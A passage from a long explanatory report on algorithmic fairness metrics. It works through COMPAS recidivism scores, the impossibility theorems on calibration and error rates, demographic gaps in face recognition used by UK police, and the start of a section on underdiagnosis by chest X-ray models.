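| Black reoffender, white non-reoffender | 0.813 | BNSP AUC |

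With only two groups, each group is the other's background, so the two xAUCs are the same as the BPSN and BNSP AUCs that Borkan and colleagues proposed in the same year. If the data also included Hispanic defendants, each group's background would be a mixture of the other groups, and the two approaches would give different numbers.

The score ranks people slightly better among Black defendants than among white defendants. Across groups, it often fails to rank a white reoffender above a Black non-reoffender, but seldom fails to rank a Black reoffender above a white non-reoffender. A different training method, designed to produce good rankings, gave almost the same results (0.599 and 0.827 for these two comparisons, respectively), so the choice of model is unlikely to be the cause of the gap.

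If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the table implies an upward shift of about 0.4 standard deviations for Black non-reoffenders and 0.5 for Black reoffenders. The AEGs would be roughly 0.10 and 0.14. These shifts are far smaller than the one in Perspective's first model, but the BPSN AUC is similar to that model's 0.57 for "gay" because reoffending is hard to predict. Even with no shift, the BPSN AUC here would be only about 0.7.

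Kallus and Zhou also compared each group's members with everyone who had the opposite outcome. A white reoffender scored higher than a random non-reoffender 64.1% of the time, compared with 76.6% for a Black reoffender. A random reoffender scored higher than a white non-reoffender 78.1% of the time and a Black non-reoffender 69.8% of the time. Because the gap is wider among reoffenders, Kallus and Zhou attribute the disparity more to low scores for white reoffenders than to high scores for Black non-reoffenders. At the extreme, the model rated 15 white reoffenders as safer than nearly every Black defendant who did not reoffend.

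These results are for a model trained on the COMPAS data, but a rough check using ProPublica's counts shows the same kind of shift in COMPAS itself. If a low score counts as 0 and any other score as 1, with ties counting half, the AUC is 0.64 within each group, while the BPSN AUC is 0.54 and the BNSP AUC is 0.74.

### Groups with different risks

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) make the strongest objection to treating this shift as bias. They argue that a group's error rates depend on its risk distribution, the spread of its members' true probabilities of reoffending. If two groups have different risk distributions, their error rates will generally differ too, however good the scores are.

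Suppose a model gives everyone a score of 0.2 or 0.8, and the scores are calibrated in both groups, so 20% of the people who score 0.2 reoffend, as do 80% of those who score 0.8. The groups differ only in that 20% of group A and 80% of group B score 0.8. The threshold is 0.5.

| Per 1,000 members | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8 and reoffend | 160 | 640 |
| Score 0.8 and do not reoffend | 40 | 160 |
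| Score 0.2 and reoffend | 160 | 40 |
| Score 0.2 and do not reoffend | 640 | 160 |
| False positive rate | 40 / 680 = 5.9% | 160 / 320 = 50% |
| True positive rate | 160 / 320 = 50% | 640 / 680 = 94% |

Because there are only two possible scores and ties count as half, each AEG is half the difference between the groups' rates. For group B, the AEG is (0.94 − 0.50) / 2 = 0.22 among positives and (0.50 − 0.059) / 2 = 0.22 among negatives. The AUC is 0.72 within both groups, the BPSN AUC is 0.50 and the BNSP AUC is 0.94. All these measures indicate a larger upward shift than in the COMPAS data, even though the scores are calibrated.

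This may seem to conflict with the simulations by Borkan and colleagues, in which changing the number of positives in a group left the new measures unchanged. They held the score distribution of each set fixed while they changed its size. With a calibrated model, the distributions change as well. If f(s) is the share of a group with score s, and π is the group's base rate, then

share of the group's positives with score s = s × f(s) / π

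share of the group's negatives with score s = (1 − s) × f(s) / (1 − π).

Both depend on f(s), so in a group with more high-risk members, high scores are more common among people who reoffend and also among those who don't.

Corbett-Davies and Goel use an economists' term, infra-marginality, for the problem of judging decisions by such averages. Suppose a court wants to detain defendants only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. If r is the probability that a defendant would commit a violent crime after release, detention is worthwhile when

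r × benefit of preventing the crime > cost of detention.

If preventing a crime does four times as much good as detaining one person does harm, the threshold for detention is a risk of 25%. A court that applies this threshold to everyone holds both groups to the same standard. Whether it does so depends on how it treats people whose risk is near 25%. A group's false positive rate also depends on people whose risk is far from 25%, so it can differ between groups even when the court applies the same threshold to both.

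Corbett-Davies and Goel then estimated the risk of violent reoffending in Broward County, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. If a court detained defendants whose risk was above 25%, the least harmful way to equalise the false positive rates would be to raise the threshold to 31% for Black defendants and lower it to 17% for white defendants. (The paper gives these two figures the other way round, but that would widen the gap in false positive rates, and its discussion of who is harmed fits the order given here.) The court would then detain some white defendants while releasing Black defendants with a higher risk. Since most victims of violent crime know the offender, Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that Black communities would suffer from the additional crime, so both groups could be worse off.

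Developers can equalize error rates by using worse information about the group with more errors, although some researchers hope that requiring equal rates would push them to collect better information. Corbett-Davies and Goel demonstrated this with the Broward data by gradually merging high-risk and low-risk Black defendants and giving each merged group its average score. As the scores became less informative, fewer Black defendants exceeded the threshold, and their false positive rate fell. It matched the rate for white defendants only when the AUC for Black defendants had dropped from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance. At that point, which Black defendants exceeded the threshold would depend largely on luck.

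In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, the longer journal version, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extend the argument to a broader set of fairness definitions. They conclude that policies designed to satisfy these definitions are typically "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that some other policy would do better on all the goals at stake.

### Telling an accurate difference from an error

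Comparing reoffending rates at the same score helps distinguish the two kinds of shift. In the worked example at the start of the report, the same score corresponded to very different probabilities of being positive in the two groups. But a given COMPAS score corresponds to roughly the same probability for Black and white defendants, at least when the predicted outcome is arrest.

The same COMPAS score corresponds to a lower risk of reoffending for women than for men. In Broward County, fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A woman with a 7 was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a 5, and Corbett-Davies and Goel found a similar difference across the whole range of scores. A judge who applied one threshold to both would detain some women while releasing men with a higher risk. Northpointe offers a separate version for women,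 but Broward County did not use it, according to ProPublica.

The AEGs might well fail to detect this error. Since women reoffend less often than men with similar records, accurate scores would probably be lower for women, among both reoffenders and non-reoffenders. Scoring women too high would bring the distributions closer together and could push the AEGs towards zero. A gap of zero between groups with different base rates can therefore be a sign of an error in the scores.

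### What calibration can conceal

Scores that are calibrated on the recorded outcome can still be biased if the outcome is recorded unfairly. Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, and police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 32% and 20%. A model that predicts arrests accurately will give the first group higher scores on average, although its members are no more likely to reoffend. A calibration check won't detect this bias, because it uses the same arrest records. The annotators who misread African American English caused a similar problem, since their labels agreed with the model's mistakes.

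Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offences, particularly minor ones such as drug use. They suggest predicting arrests for violent crime instead, which researchers believe are less affected. In Broward County, however, the difference in rearrest rates between Black and white defendants is proportionally larger for violent offences (21% against 12%) than for all offences (51% against 39%). Uneven enforcement of minor offences therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though it may still have inflated the COMPAS scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that differences in reoffending are a product of past discrimination, but argue that this doesn't make an estimate of someone's current risk inaccurate.

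A calibrated score can also leave out information that would help some members of a group. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to people because of where they live. A bank that wanted to avoid lending to Black applicants could score everyone by postcode and ignore income and credit history. If Black and white applicants in the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank could still refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in postcodes with many defaults.

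Suppose someone replaces the individual scores in the two-score example with each group's base rate, so that everyone in group A scores 0.32 and everyone in group B scores 0.68. The new scores are perfectly calibrated. At a threshold of 0.5, though, the classifier flags nobody in group A and everyone in group B, including the 200 people in every 1,000 whose risk is only 20%. The AUC within each group falls from 0.72 to 0.5, so checking it would expose the problem here. The model that Kallus and Zhou trained shows no sign of this problem, and it ranks Black defendants slightly more accurately than white defendants. But the AUC doesn't measure how well a model might have done with information that nobody collected.

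Kallus and Zhou present the xAUC only as a way to diagnose possible problems with a model. They say that, when base rates differ, calling a disparity unjust presumes "equipoise", by which they mean that a random Black non-reoffender and a random white non-reoffender should face similar risks of being ranked too high, whatever the rates of reoffending in their groups. This is a moral position that the data can neither confirm nor refute.

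Much of the disagreement is about which people a fair score should treat alike. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare people with the same estimated risk, which is all a judge can know at the time. ProPublica compared people who later behaved in the same way. In the two-score example, it is true both that a person with a risk of 0.8 is treated the same in either group and that someone who will not reoffend is more than eight times as likely to be flagged in group B.

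### Why the criteria conflict

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the conflict is nearly unavoidable. They considered three conditions:

- scores are calibrated within each group;
- the average score of people who reoffend is the same in both groups;
- the average score of people who do not reoffend is the same in both groups.

All three conditions can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. Even satisfying them approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions.

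A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of non-reoffenders and y the average score of reoffenders, each the same in both groups. In a calibrated model, a group's average score equals its base rate π, so

π = (1 − π) × x + π × y, or equivalently π × (1 − y + x) = x.

For given values of x and y, this equation has only one solution for π, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where every non-reoffender scores 0 and every reoffender scores 1. Then x = 0 and y = 1, and the equation holds for every π.

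COMPAS cannot meet the exception for perfect prediction, because no questionnaire reveals for certain who will reoffend. Toxicity models could come closer. A reader can see that "I am a gay man" is harmless, so a good classifier could score it correctly however many other comments about gay people are toxic. But toxicity models still make mistakes, and comments about gay or lesbian people in Civil Comments were toxic much more often than comments in general. So part of the shift on those real comments might remain even if a model were calibrated for every group. The template sentences avoid this problem because the base rate is the same for every term.

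Alexandra Chouldechova proved a related result for yes-or-no predictions in 2017. If PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend, then

false positive rate = π / (1 − π) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × true positive rate.

This formula gives a rough estimate of how much the base rates contribute to the gap that ProPublica found. For white defendants, the PPV was 59.1% and the true positive rate was 52.3%. If Black defendants had the same values but their own base rate of 51.4%, their false positive rate would be 38%. The actual false positive rates were 44.8% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. Most of the gap would therefore remain even if the PPV and true positive rate were the same for both groups.

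### How much unfairness there is to distribute

The impossibility theorem does not tell a developer how large the violations must be. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, published in January 2026, provides an exact answer for models that are calibrated on the whole population, though not necessarily in each group:

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (group B's share of positives − group B's share of negatives).

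Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' reoffending rates among people with the same score. Both are weighted sums that give more weight to outcomes or scores that are common and in which both groups are well represented. The paper calls the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

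In the two-score example, suppose the groups are the same size. Someone with a score of 0.8 has a 0.8 probability of reoffending, so the expected squared error is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. A score of 0.2 has the same expected error. Group B supplies 68% of the positives and 32% of the negatives, a difference of 0.36, so the budget is 0.16 × 0.36 = 0.058. The table compares this model with two less informative ones.

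| Scores | Mean squared error | Imbalance | Miscalibration | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or 0.8, according to individual risk | 0.160 | 0.058 | 0 | 0.058 |
| 0.32 for group A, 0.68 for group B | 0.218 | 0.078 | 0 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 for everyone | 0.250 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

Giving everyone a score of 0.5 removes the score shift completely, but that score then means a 32% risk in group A and a 68% risk in group B, and the total is more than 50% larger than with the original scores. An adjustment that leaves the error unchanged can only reduce one kind of unfairness by increasing the other. A more accurate model reduces the total, so better information about defendants would ease the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues identified.

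Experiments on the COMPAS data support this. As the researchers gave four types of model more information about each defendant, both the squared error and the sum of imbalance and miscalibration fell, closely following the formula. They also tested several published methods for making models fairer, which tended to reduce one kind of unfairness while increasing the other. The total usually grew because the models became less accurate.

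The total is a limited measure of harm because opposite shifts can cancel out. The identity also assumes the recorded outcomes are true, so it cannot account for biased arrests.

The conflict need not arise when the outcome is measured on a scale instead of as yes or no. In the paper's example, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model's only input is whether a person's outcome lies in the upper or lower half. It predicts 0.75 for the upper half and 0.25 for the lower. One group makes up 90% of the people in the upper half and 10% of those in the lower half, but within each half, outcomes are distributed the same way in both groups. The predictions are calibrated in both groups, and people with the same outcome receive the same score, even though the predictions are imperfect and the groups have very different average outcomes.

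### When even one error rate cannot be equal

The theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues does not rule out equalising just one error rate between groups while keeping the scores calibrated. Earlier researchers had found a way to do this, but it essentially requires replacing some people's predictions at random. *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) shows that for many ordinary score distributions, neither rate can be equal.

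The result requires two conditions. First, a given score must correspond to the same reoffending rate in both groups, and higher scores must correspond to higher rates. The scores do not have to be probabilities, so COMPAS's scale from 1 to 10 qualifies. Second, the ratio p(x) / q(x), where p(x) and q(x) are the shares of the two groups with score x, must never fall as x increases. Two bell curves of equal width satisfy this second condition, and so do the two groups in the example with scores of 0.2 and 0.8.

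When both conditions hold and the base rates differ, the group with the higher base rate has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate at every threshold that does not put everyone on the same side. Both of its AEGs are also positive. Because a given score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in each group, the ratio between the groups' reoffenders at each score is p(x) / q(x) times a constant, and the ratio for non-reoffenders is the same with a different constant. Reoffenders and non-reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate therefore both tend to score higher than their counterparts in the other group, as they would if a faulty model had shifted the group's scores upward.

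Camp also calculates a minimum size for the gaps. Let P be the group with the higher base rate and Q the other. At least one of these inequalities must hold:

FNR of Q / FNR of P ≥ base rate of P / base rate of Q

FPR of P / FPR of Q ≥ (1 − base rate of Q) / (1 − base rate of P)

In the COMPAS data, the scores are approximately calibrated by race, and the ratio of Black to white defendants rises with the score. Given the base rates in ProPublica's data, either the false negative rate for white defendants must be at least 1.31 times the rate for Black defendants, or the false positive rate for Black defendants must be at least 1.25 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratios are 1.70 and 1.91, respectively. Some disparity was therefore inevitable with calibrated scores and these distributions, but the minimum is well below what ProPublica found. The rest of the disparity depends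 on the shape of the distributions and the position of the threshold.

Those distributions depend partly on whom the police arrest. Camp, building on an example by Corbett-Davies and Goel, imagines a county where police start arresting many more Black residents for minor offences. Most of these new defendants have a low risk of reoffending. In Broward County, COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend. Adding about 1,640 low-scoring people who also did not reoffend would reduce the false positive rate to 23.4%, about the same as for white defendants. The original defendants' scores would not change, so the apparent improvement would come entirely from the additional arrests. If police also stopped arresting white residents for minor offences, the false positive rate could become higher for white defendants than for Black defendants, even though the change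 in policing had harmed Black residents.

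## Face recognition: a shift that matters only in the tail

Part of the shift in COMPAS scores came from different base rates and from the difficulty of predicting who will reoffend. Neither explains much of the shift in face recognition, where a good algorithm can almost always tell whether two photographs show the same person. But many face recognition systems make so many comparisons that they need a very low rate of false matches. At such a low rate, a modest shift in one group's scores can multiply that group's errors while its AUC stays practically perfect.

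### Matching faces as classifying pairs

A face recognition system classifies pairs of photographs. An algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers that describes the face, compares the two lists and gives the pair a similarity score. A genuine pair shows the same person twice and counts as a positive example. An impostor pair shows two different people and counts as a negative example, even if neither is posing as someone else. The system reports a match when the score exceeds the threshold. Engineers call the false positive rate the false match rate, and the false negative rate the false non-match rate.

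Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, but a police search compares one photograph, called the probe, with every image in a database. Searching a million images gives a million chances of a false match, so these searches need a high threshold. Automated systems also need high thresholds, because people seldom check the results. NIST, the US government's measurement institute, gives aircraft boarding and access control as examples.

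To compare groups, testers usually pair different people of the same sex, of similar age and from the same part of the world. Such pairs tend to look more alike, so most false matches occur among them. Random pairs would hide the problem because most would contain people who look quite different.

Impostor scores can run higher in one group if the algorithm was trained on few people from that group. It may then learn too little about what distinguishes their faces and score them all as rather similar. Genuine scores need not change much, since two photographs of the same person remain similar. The shift can therefore affect almost only the negatives, unlike the shift in the early toxicity models, which raised the scores of both harmless and toxic comments.

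### A 43-fold gap that the AUC misses

Suppose impostor scores are normally distributed with mean 0 in group A and mean 1 in group B. Genuine scores have mean 8 in both groups, and every standard deviation is 1. The threshold is 4.

| Threshold | False match rate, group A | False match rate, group B | Ratio | False non-match rate, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7 | below 0.0001% |
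| 3 | 0.135% | 2.3% | 17 | below 0.0001% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.135% | 43 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 110 | 0.135% |

At a threshold of 4, a stranger from group B is 43 times as likely to produce a false match as a stranger from group A. Yet the lowest AUC is about 0.9999996, whether the genuine and impostor pairs come from the same group or different groups.

The AUC misses the gap because it weights every impostor pair equally, and false matches are a tiny share of those pairs. Even if the top 0.1% of a group's impostor pairs outscored every genuine pair, the AUC could still be 0.999. The AEG among impostor pairs detects the shift, with a value of 0.26, but that value is the same whether the system runs at a threshold of 2 or 5. An operator therefore can't tell from it whether the false match rates differ 7-fold or 110-fold.

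The ratio grows with the threshold because a bell curve falls by a larger proportion with each step away from its centre. The difference shrinks, from 13.6 percentage points at a threshold of 2 to 0.13 points at 4. A higher threshold can therefore seem to make the bias worse or better, depending on whether one reports the ratio or the difference.

A small difference in percentage points can still matter a great deal in a search. Suppose the police search a database of 1,000 people for someone who isn't in it, and everyone in the database is from that person's group. If errors in the comparisons are independent, the search returns at least one false match about 3% of the time in group A and 74% of the time in group B.

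### Measuring the tail

A partial AUC is the area under only part of the ROC curve, such as the part with false positive rates below 0.003%. Dividing this area by the width of that part gives the probability that a random genuine pair outscores an impostor pair drawn from the highest-scoring 0.003% of impostor pairs. In the example, this probability is 0.9999 for group A and 0.996 for group B.

The partial AUC shows the difference but does not directly measure the shift. Each group's curve uses that group's own false positive rate. A rate of 0.003% corresponds to a threshold of about 4 in group A and 5 in group B, so a system with one threshold cannot have that rate in both groups.

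The more direct test is to apply the threshold that the system will use, calculate each group's false match rate and divide one by the other. This requires a lot of impostor pairs, nearly a million to see about 30 false matches in group A at a threshold of 4. Photographs of 1,400 people supply that many, because each can be paired with all the others, but the pairs are not independent, so one person with a face that resembles many others may cause many of the false matches.

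A ratio is also very sensitive to the lower of its two rates. If that rate is based on only one or two false matches, one more can halve the ratio. Testers should therefore report both rates and their uncertainty along with the ratio.

### NIST's demographic tests

NIST published its first large study of demographic differences in face recognition in December 2019, using 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. In one-to-one comparisons, false match rates for Asian and African American faces were often 10 to 100 times those for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Several algorithms developed in Asia did not show such a large gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the training images were partly responsible.

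False non-matches followed a different pattern. According to the study's summary, reproduced by Explore AI Ethics (2019), white and African American people had the lowest rates in US police photographs, which used a standard setup designed to work well across races. People born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates in border photographs, which fell short of the usual quality standards.

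NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page of continuing results with tables from March 2025, draws the same distinction. It attributes many false non-matches to poor photography, such as underexposed dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall person. False matches vary between groups even when the photographs are good, and NIST attributes this to similarity scores that are "displaced" for one group relative to another, which is a score shift that better cameras won't remove.

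For its current figures, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000. It then calculates a separate rate for each of 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age ranges and two sexes. NIST summarizes each algorithm's results in several ways, including the ratios of the highest rate to the lowest, to the arithmetic mean and to the geometric mean.

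These summaries can differ widely for the same algorithm. In the example with groups A and B, the highest rate is 43 times the lowest, 6.5 times the geometric mean and 1.95 times the arithmetic mean. With two groups, the ratio to the arithmetic mean can't exceed 2, however large the gap, because the mean is always at least half the higher rate. This matters less with NIST's 50 groups, but the geometric mean still better reflects a gap spanning several powers of ten.

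NIST cautions that its one-to-one results apply only partly to searches. Some search algorithms simply compare the probe with each image in the database and sort the scores, so the gaps between groups carry over. These gaps grow if the affected group is well represented in both the probes and the database. Other algorithms use the rest of the database to adjust the scores, which can reduce the gaps. These algorithms need separate tests.

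### Searches of British custody images

British police search the Police National Database to try to identify people seen in CCTV, phone footage or social media. They run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody images (photographs of people detained at a police station), according to the *Summary* (2025) by the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The Home Office commissioned Britain's national measurement institute to test the database's algorithm, version 5.5 of a program by the German company Cognitec.

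The results come from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory took photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some young police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images, roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men. The database contained another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches and none in 3,914. A false positive is a search where the volunteer was not in the database but the system returned anyone above the threshold.

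Without a threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. But it also returned candidates for everyone who was not in the database, so the laboratory tested five thresholds.

| Result | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct person found, everyone | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| False positives, everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
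| False positives, Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| False positives, Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| False positives, Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| False positives, Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| False positives, white women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| False positives, white men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

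The pattern closely resembles the example with groups A and B. As the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the ratio of the false positive rate for Black women to that for white women rises from about 5 to about 100, while the difference falls from 57 percentage points to 10. At 0.80, the algorithm correctly matched similar shares of both groups, 99.4% of Black women and 98.6% of white women. Joining the published points for each group into a ROC curve gives nearly equal AUCs, about 0.995 for Black women and 0.997 for white women, even though their false positive rates at 0.80 are 9.9% and 0.1%.

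The hundredfold ratio is uncertain. The white women's rate is probably based on a single search, and the laboratory reports a standard error as large as the rate. The ratio of 12 at a threshold of 0.75 is based on more data. There is clearly a gap, since the difference between white people and the other two ethnic groups at 0.80 was highly significant.

Ethnicity alone gives a misleading picture of who is affected. At a threshold of 0.80, the combined false positive rate for Black people was 5.5%, but nearly all the errors involved women. Among Asian people, men had the higher rate, though that difference could be chance. The rate also varied with age. It was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

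At a threshold of 0.90, the false positives disappeared and differences between the groups' genuine scores became visible. The algorithm found 97.9% of Asian, 91.3% of white and 86.9% of Black volunteers, and these differences were statistically significant. A very high threshold therefore replaces unequal false positives with unequal missed matches, although a missed match generally does little harm to the person missed.

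The laboratory considers a system equitable if the groups' results don't differ, if the differences are not statistically significant, or if they make no practical difference to the people concerned. The significance test is weak here because it loses power as the threshold rises and false positives become rarer, which is also where the ratio between the groups' rates is largest. At a threshold of 0.85, the false positive rates were 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women, a difference the laboratory judged too small to be significant.

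### Who ends up on the list

A false positive in a police search mainly affects someone in the database, whom officers may then treat as a suspect. It usually doesn't affect the person in the probe image. The laboratory therefore counted who appeared as the top candidate in searches for people who were not in the database.

With equal numbers of probes from each of the six groups and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the false top candidates and white men 4%. Without a threshold, the figures were 20% and 13%. The laboratory notes that a threshold increases the imbalance but reduces the number of false candidates from every group.

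Police do not search for equal numbers of people from each group, so the laboratory repeated the calculation with probes in proportion to arrests. Black women accounted for about 1% of the arrests but 9% of the false top candidates at the same threshold, while white men accounted for 69% of the arrests and 29% of the false top candidates. The differences between these shares show how much bias remains. The laboratory concludes that the choice of whom to search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias.

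None of these rates applies directly to real searches. The test database had equal numbers from each group, while the real one is about a hundred times larger and reflects whom the police have detained. More images of a group mean more chances of a lookalike. CCTV images are also much worse than the volunteers' photographs, and this can change both genuine and impostor scores.

### The threshold that police raised and lowered again

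Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the results. Documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold. The council reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

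According to the council's documents, the higher threshold greatly reduced the effect of the bias but caused a serious loss of "operational effectiveness". The published figures do not include how many of the lost matches were correct, so the seriousness of this loss is unclear. On the volunteers' clear photographs, a threshold of 0.90 still found 92% of the people who were in the database, so most of the matches it removed were false. But correct matches may score much lower on blurred CCTV images, and the police could have lost many real suspects.

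The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold police now use. According to the Home Office's summary, the algorithm at the police's setting returned the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the database. In the laboratory's results, this happened only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, which suggests that police use a threshold in that range. At those thresholds, at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database gave a false positive. The summary describes this as a higher chance of error for some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

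In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the data protection regulator's deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator about any of this, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

### Human review

The main defence of the searches is that people make the decisions. A trained operator looks at the candidates, an investigating officer checks any match the operator accepts, and police rules require further evidence before anyone acts. The Home Office says these safeguards were in place before the test. The police have since reissued their training and guidance. As of November 2025, the council's documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people the police questioned by mistake. The association of police and crime commissioners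 attributed the lack of known harm more to luck than to design (APCC, 2025).

Defenders can also point to Home Office tests that, according to Wilding and Boffey, found seven times as many correct matches after an upgrade in 2021. A higher threshold could leave a violent offender unidentified because the system doesn't return them as a candidate, whereas an officer can reject a false candidate.

Officers can still miss false matches on review, because the false candidates they see are the ones the algorithm scored as most similar to the suspect, and many will look convincing to a person too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false matches, as of March 2026. One of the people arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant and was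 detained for 11 hours, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

At the Home Office's request, the police inspectorate for England and Wales examined how forces use the searches, and it published its report in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the findings from the Guardian's coverage. Some investigators did not know that a match is intelligence, not evidence, and some made too few further enquiries before acting. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, that users submitted blurred images or images with several faces, and that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted.

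These findings show that review is a less dependable safeguard than the Home Office had suggested a year earlier, though they do not show that it usually fails. A week before the report appeared, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog.

### Algorithms with smaller gaps

The bias is avoidable. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions of its software are more accurate and much less biased than the one the police use (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). In slides with results up to 2026, NIST's Patrick Grother lists the use of old algorithms as a risk because accuracy has improved so much. As early as 2022, the French company Idemia announced nearly identical false match rates across groups in NIST's one-to-one test, according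 to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*.

The Home Office chose an Idemia algorithm to replace Cognitec's. The National Physical Laboratory tested it with the same volunteers and a nearly identical database, and got much better results (*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm*, 2025). Genuine scores ranged from 3,981 to 18,922, and the highest impostor score in any search was 3,051. Any threshold between the two, such as 3,500, produced no false positives or false negatives for any group.

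Some of the shift may remain in the impostor scores, below that gap. At a threshold of 2,010, chosen to give an overall false positive rate of 5%, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, though the differences between the six groups were not statistically significant. If the highest impostor scores follow bell curves of equal width, the shift between Black and white women is about half a standard deviation, compared with about 1.6 for Cognitec's algorithm. Any remaining shift does no harm in the test because genuine scores are so much higher that nobody needs a threshold near the impostor scores.

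Live systems, which compare passers-by with a watchlist, also do well at strict settings. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested NEC's algorithm, which two British forces use. At a threshold of 0.60, the test found no significant differences between groups and one false match per 6,000 people with a watchlist of 10,000, as Computer Weekly reported. At 0.58 and 0.56, false matches were more common and disproportionately affected Black people, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. The laboratory's 2026 test of Corsight's system found one false match per 5,700 people with a watchlist of 18,000 and one per 57,000 with a tenth as many images. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports no significant differences between groups in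 that test.

The Idemia test had no false positives in 3,914 searches, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.08%, or 19 in 25,000 searches. The searches were not independent, since they involved only 401 people, of whom 60 were Black women. Even if 5% of Black women had a lookalike in a similar database who would trigger a false match, a test with 60 of them might find none. Searching 19 million images instead of 180,000 makes such a lookalike more likely. The laboratory warns that poor images may require a different threshold, and the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that the algorithm's accuracy and fairness will be monitored in use.

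## Chest X-rays: a shifted score or a weaker classifier

A good face recognition algorithm separates matching from non-matching photographs almost perfectly, so unequal false match rates come mainly from shifted scores. Models that detect disease on chest X-rays make far more mistakes in every group. If such a model misses disease more often in Black patients than in white patients, the Black patients' scores may be shifted, or the model may be worse at telling sick Black patients from healthy ones. A new threshold can correct a shift, but it can't make the model better at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

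### Sick patients whom the models cleared

For *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks on three public collections of X-rays, separately and combined. MIMIC-CXR comes from a hospital in Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and ChestX-ray14 from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health. Together they contain 707,626 images of about 160,000 patients. The researchers had patients' age and sex for all three, but race and type of insurance only for MIMIC-CXR.

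The study examines the label "no finding", which is positive when an X-ray shows none of the listed diseases. A false positive is a sick patient the model clears, and the researchers call the false positive rate the underdiagnosis rate. A false negative is a healthy patient the model flags as possibly sick. If a hospital used the model to decide which patients doctors see first, clearing a sick patient would usually be the worse error, because it could delay treatment.

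With one threshold for everyone, the underdiagnosis rate in MIMIC-CXR was higher for women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert. In ChestX-ray14, men and people over 80 had the highest rates, but the images came from a hospital that admits only patients with illnesses its researchers are studying, and the test set included few people over 80.

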